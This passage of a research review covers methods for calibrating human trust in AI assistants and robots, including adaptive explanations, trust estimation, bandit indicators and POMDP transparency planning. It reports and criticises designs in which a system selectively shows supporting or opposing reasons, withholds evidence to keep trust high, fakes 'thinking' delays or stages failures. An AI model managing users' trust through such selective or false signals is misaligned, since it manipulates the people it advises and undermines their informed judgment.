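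Specific feedback may work better than a general warning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people relied heavily on language models from the first trial, and only true feedback about the models' failures reduced this reliance. Even then, it fell to near chance only among people who were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model had argued for a false position four times in a row.

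### Reasons for and reasons against

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) is the most detailed test of adapting information to trust. It covers decision aids, which give advice and leave the decision to a person. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated assistant's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which answer was correct, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

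Trust predicted what people did when the assistant disagreed with them. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures pool many people, so they may partly reflect lasting differences between trusting and wary doctors.

Neither following nor ignoring the assistant was a good habit. On the science questions, people working alone were right 67% of the time and the assistant 71%, and its mistakes were random, so it was right in only about 55% of disagreements. A second version, which overstated its confidence, was right 64% of the time overall and in about 47% of disagreements, so some distrust of it was justified. Srinivasan and Thomason's rule responds to very high or low trust without checking whether that trust is mistaken. They suggest comparing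 trust with the assistant's real ability as a next step.

When trust was 4 or lower, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation giving reasons its answer might be wrong. The table gives the range of results across three settings (doctors, and laypeople with each version of the assistant), relative to an assistant that never adapted.

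| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) | down 13–31% | |
| Accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) | | down 10–23% |
| Both errors added together | down 9–38% | down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | up 10–19% | up 8–20% |

Timing mattered, since showing supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations lost faith in them after seeing many that argued for wrong answers.

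They also found that a forced ten-second pause before the final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help.

In the last experiment, 60 people answered science questions with advice from a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which for half of them adapted to their trust. The model worked through each question ten times, gave the majority answer as its advice, and used the size of the majority as its confidence. The adaptive version showed the reasoning behind one of the majority answers when trust was low, and behind a dissenting answer, if there was one, when trust was high. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with adaptation and 65.1% without it, and over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with adaptation and 56.4% without it. Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for these differences.

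### When nobody reports their trust

In these experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, which operators would not keep doing for long. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer trust from the record of the interaction. They tested a regression model and four simple formulas, such as the assistant's accuracy over the last five problems. The estimates correlated only moderately with reported trust (between 0.25 and 0.51). None of the methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and its maximum is 1.

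Misreading an operator's trust is a problem for every design in this field. A robot that follows trust may hold back for no reason, and one that manages trust may deliberately fail in front of someone who was already wary. A robot that only gives information would give it at the wrong moment, which probably does less harm, though the doctors' results suggest it still does some.

Better estimators of trust may be possible. The four formulas used whether the assistant or the user had been right and, in one case, the assistant's confidence, but they ignored whether the user took the advice. Xu's OPTIMo relied heavily on the equivalent signal, the supervisor's takeovers. Trust may be harder to estimate from chatbot conversations because, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), the logs show little of users' private beliefs or later decisions.

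Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, still ask people directly, but only now and then. Their method estimates a range of possible values for trust, perceived risk and workload from whether a driver has the automation switched on and from ratings the driver gives when the car stops at certain junctions. In a simulator experiment with 20 drivers, it was better than a standard particle filter at predicting whether drivers would use the automation. The automation never made an error in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how well the method tracks trust after a failure.

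### Learning whose opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid estimating trust as an attitude. They treat reliance as trust, and measure miscalibration as the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinion:

$$T = G - g$$

$G$ is the reward for making the best decision every time, and $g$ is the reward the team earned. Their indicator is based on a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an option to suit the situation and uses the reward to adjust later choices. Before each decision, the indicator estimates the best answer and marks the human's or the AI's opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate.

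Henrique and Santos ran the indicator on data from three earlier studies, in which people predicted speed-dating choices, estimated whether released defendants would break their terms, or diagnosed lesions from colonoscopy videos. Judging by the rewards in the colonoscopy data, the endoscopists were right 80% of the time before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% afterwards, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The best of three bandit algorithms reached 96%. Henrique and Santos report an overall gain in reward of 10 to 38%, which roughly fits a comparison with the AI's advice alone. Compared with the decisions of the human-AI teams, the gains in their main results range from 14% to 51%.

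A different algorithm performed best on each dataset, and choosing the wrong one could lead to poor results. A decision-tree bandit was right about 75% of the time on the colonoscopy data, worse than the endoscopists alone. The method also needs immediate feedback on the outcome of each decision, and nobody has shown the indicator to people while they were deciding.

The measure is too broad because it counts lost reward as miscalibrated trust even when the doctor and the AI are both wrong and trusting either one differently would not help. The operator would also have to work out how far to trust the indicator.

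### Planning how much to show

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a POMDP that controls automation transparency, meaning how much of the evidence behind its advice a simulated robot shows. As in Guo and colleagues' simulation, the robot scans buildings and recommends light or heavy protection. At low transparency it gives only its finding and recommendation. Medium transparency adds a bar showing the building's danger level, based on sensor readings, and high transparency also adds seven thermal images of the inside.

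The hidden state is the person's trust and workload, each either low or high. The planner infers trust from whether people take the advice, and workload from how quickly they respond. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 online participants. The fitted model predicts that people with high trust take the advice 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time, so "trust" in this model is nearly the same as compliance.

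The robot's recommendation on its own was less useful than it looked. Searching a building took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen. Half the buildings contained gunmen and the robot was right 70% of the time, so a building it reported as clear still had a 30% chance of containing them, and searching it in light armour would take 9 seconds on average. Anyone who saw only the recommendation should have worn heavy armour everywhere, but participants did not know how often the robot failed.

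This helps explain the results of the follow-up experiments, which included 197 people after exclusions. Always showing the images led to the best decisions but slowed people down. The adaptive policies fell between always showing the least and always showing the most in both decision quality and speed. They let designers trade one for the other, but those who care mainly about correct decisions should show everything.

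The planner also withholds evidence to protect trust. Under one policy, the robot shows as little information as possible when it recommends heavy armour to a trusting person who has a low workload and whose last experience with the robot was good, because this is most likely to keep trust high. The trust is justified in this case, since heavy armour is the better choice, but the person never learns why the images are missing.

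Later work has developed the approach in different ways. According to *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), researchers have built a similar model of trust and workload for partly automated driving. Herse, Vitale and Williams, in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, used a POMDP to adapt an agent's features, but tested the method only in simulation. For remote operators of autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes adjusting the detail and timing of explanations to the operator's state and the risk, but it warns that transparency doesn't always calibrate trust.

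### From decision aids to robots

Ding and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason, and Henrique and Santos all studied decision aids, as did Akash and colleagues, whose simulated robot only gives advice. A person can weigh advice before anything happens, but an operator may have only a second or two to react once an arm starts moving towards a glass, so a robot would often have to inform the operator before the job begins. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants also learned the right answer after every problem, whereas an operator sees a broken glass straight away but may never find out about a survivor whom a drone missed.

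Two studies of machines that act give some evidence that information can correct mistaken trust. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had 116 people choose between inspecting for potholes by hand and using a drone's automatic inspection, whose reliability could change with the weather. Their system detected mistaken trust from people's behaviour and showed a simple cue, which significantly improved calibration when people trusted the drone too much. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) designed an automated vehicle that encouraged drivers who trusted it too little and warned those who trusted it too much, which shortened periods of miscalibrated trust by about 40% on average. Neither study compared these messages with a robot that changed its autonomy or planned its actions around trust.

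### Choosing which half of the truth to tell

Choosing what to show people based on how much they trust the system is a way of steering them. An assistant could give two doctors the same diagnosis but show one only reasons to believe it and the other only reasons to doubt it. Neither would know what had been left out, so the selection could mislead them even if every statement were true. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points to evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support.

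Parts of Srinivasan and Thomason's method support this objection. They prompted a language model to write the simulated assistant's explanations, asking it to make a convincing case for an option "even if you don't believe" it was correct. The message that the AI was thinking was false. Srinivasan and Thomason write that they don't condone manipulating users by misrepresenting an AI's beliefs, and they encourage designers to disclose that the assistant models trust. By the criteria for manipulation that Carroll and colleagues collected, that disclosure would make the influence less covert, but it would still be intentional.

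The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell in all three settings, which is the best evidence that counter-explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad and didn't just raise or lower their trust. If a counter-explanation only made people 10 points less likely to accept any advice, over-reliance would fall by 10 points, under-reliance would rise by 10, and the sum would stay the same.

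Unlike a staged failure, a true statement, such as a robot's breakage record, can also remain useful to an operator who knows why the robot mentioned it. This reply holds only if the reasons the system gives are ones it really has. The experiment with the real language model came closer to meeting this condition, because the counter-explanations came from the model's own dissenting answers and none were shown when all ten answers agreed.

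People also have to be able to weigh the reasons. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that poor knowledge of AI and poor self-assessment can undermine appropriate reliance even when people get extra guidance. The protection would also weaken if designers trained the system to time its messages based on results. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a score weighing the two kinds of error could serve as a training reward, and note that a company might care more about over-reliance because of its potential liability. If that reward covered a whole session, the system would again be rewarded for managing the user's trust.

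Showing every operator the reasons for and against would avoid this selection. It takes longer, and the doctors did worse when supporting explanations were always shown. But Srinivasan and Thomason never tested an assistant that gave both kinds of reasons on every problem, so it is unknown how much of the benefit comes from adapting to trust and how much from seeing the other side. In the meantime, a robot could choose which reasons to show first and let the operator open the rest.
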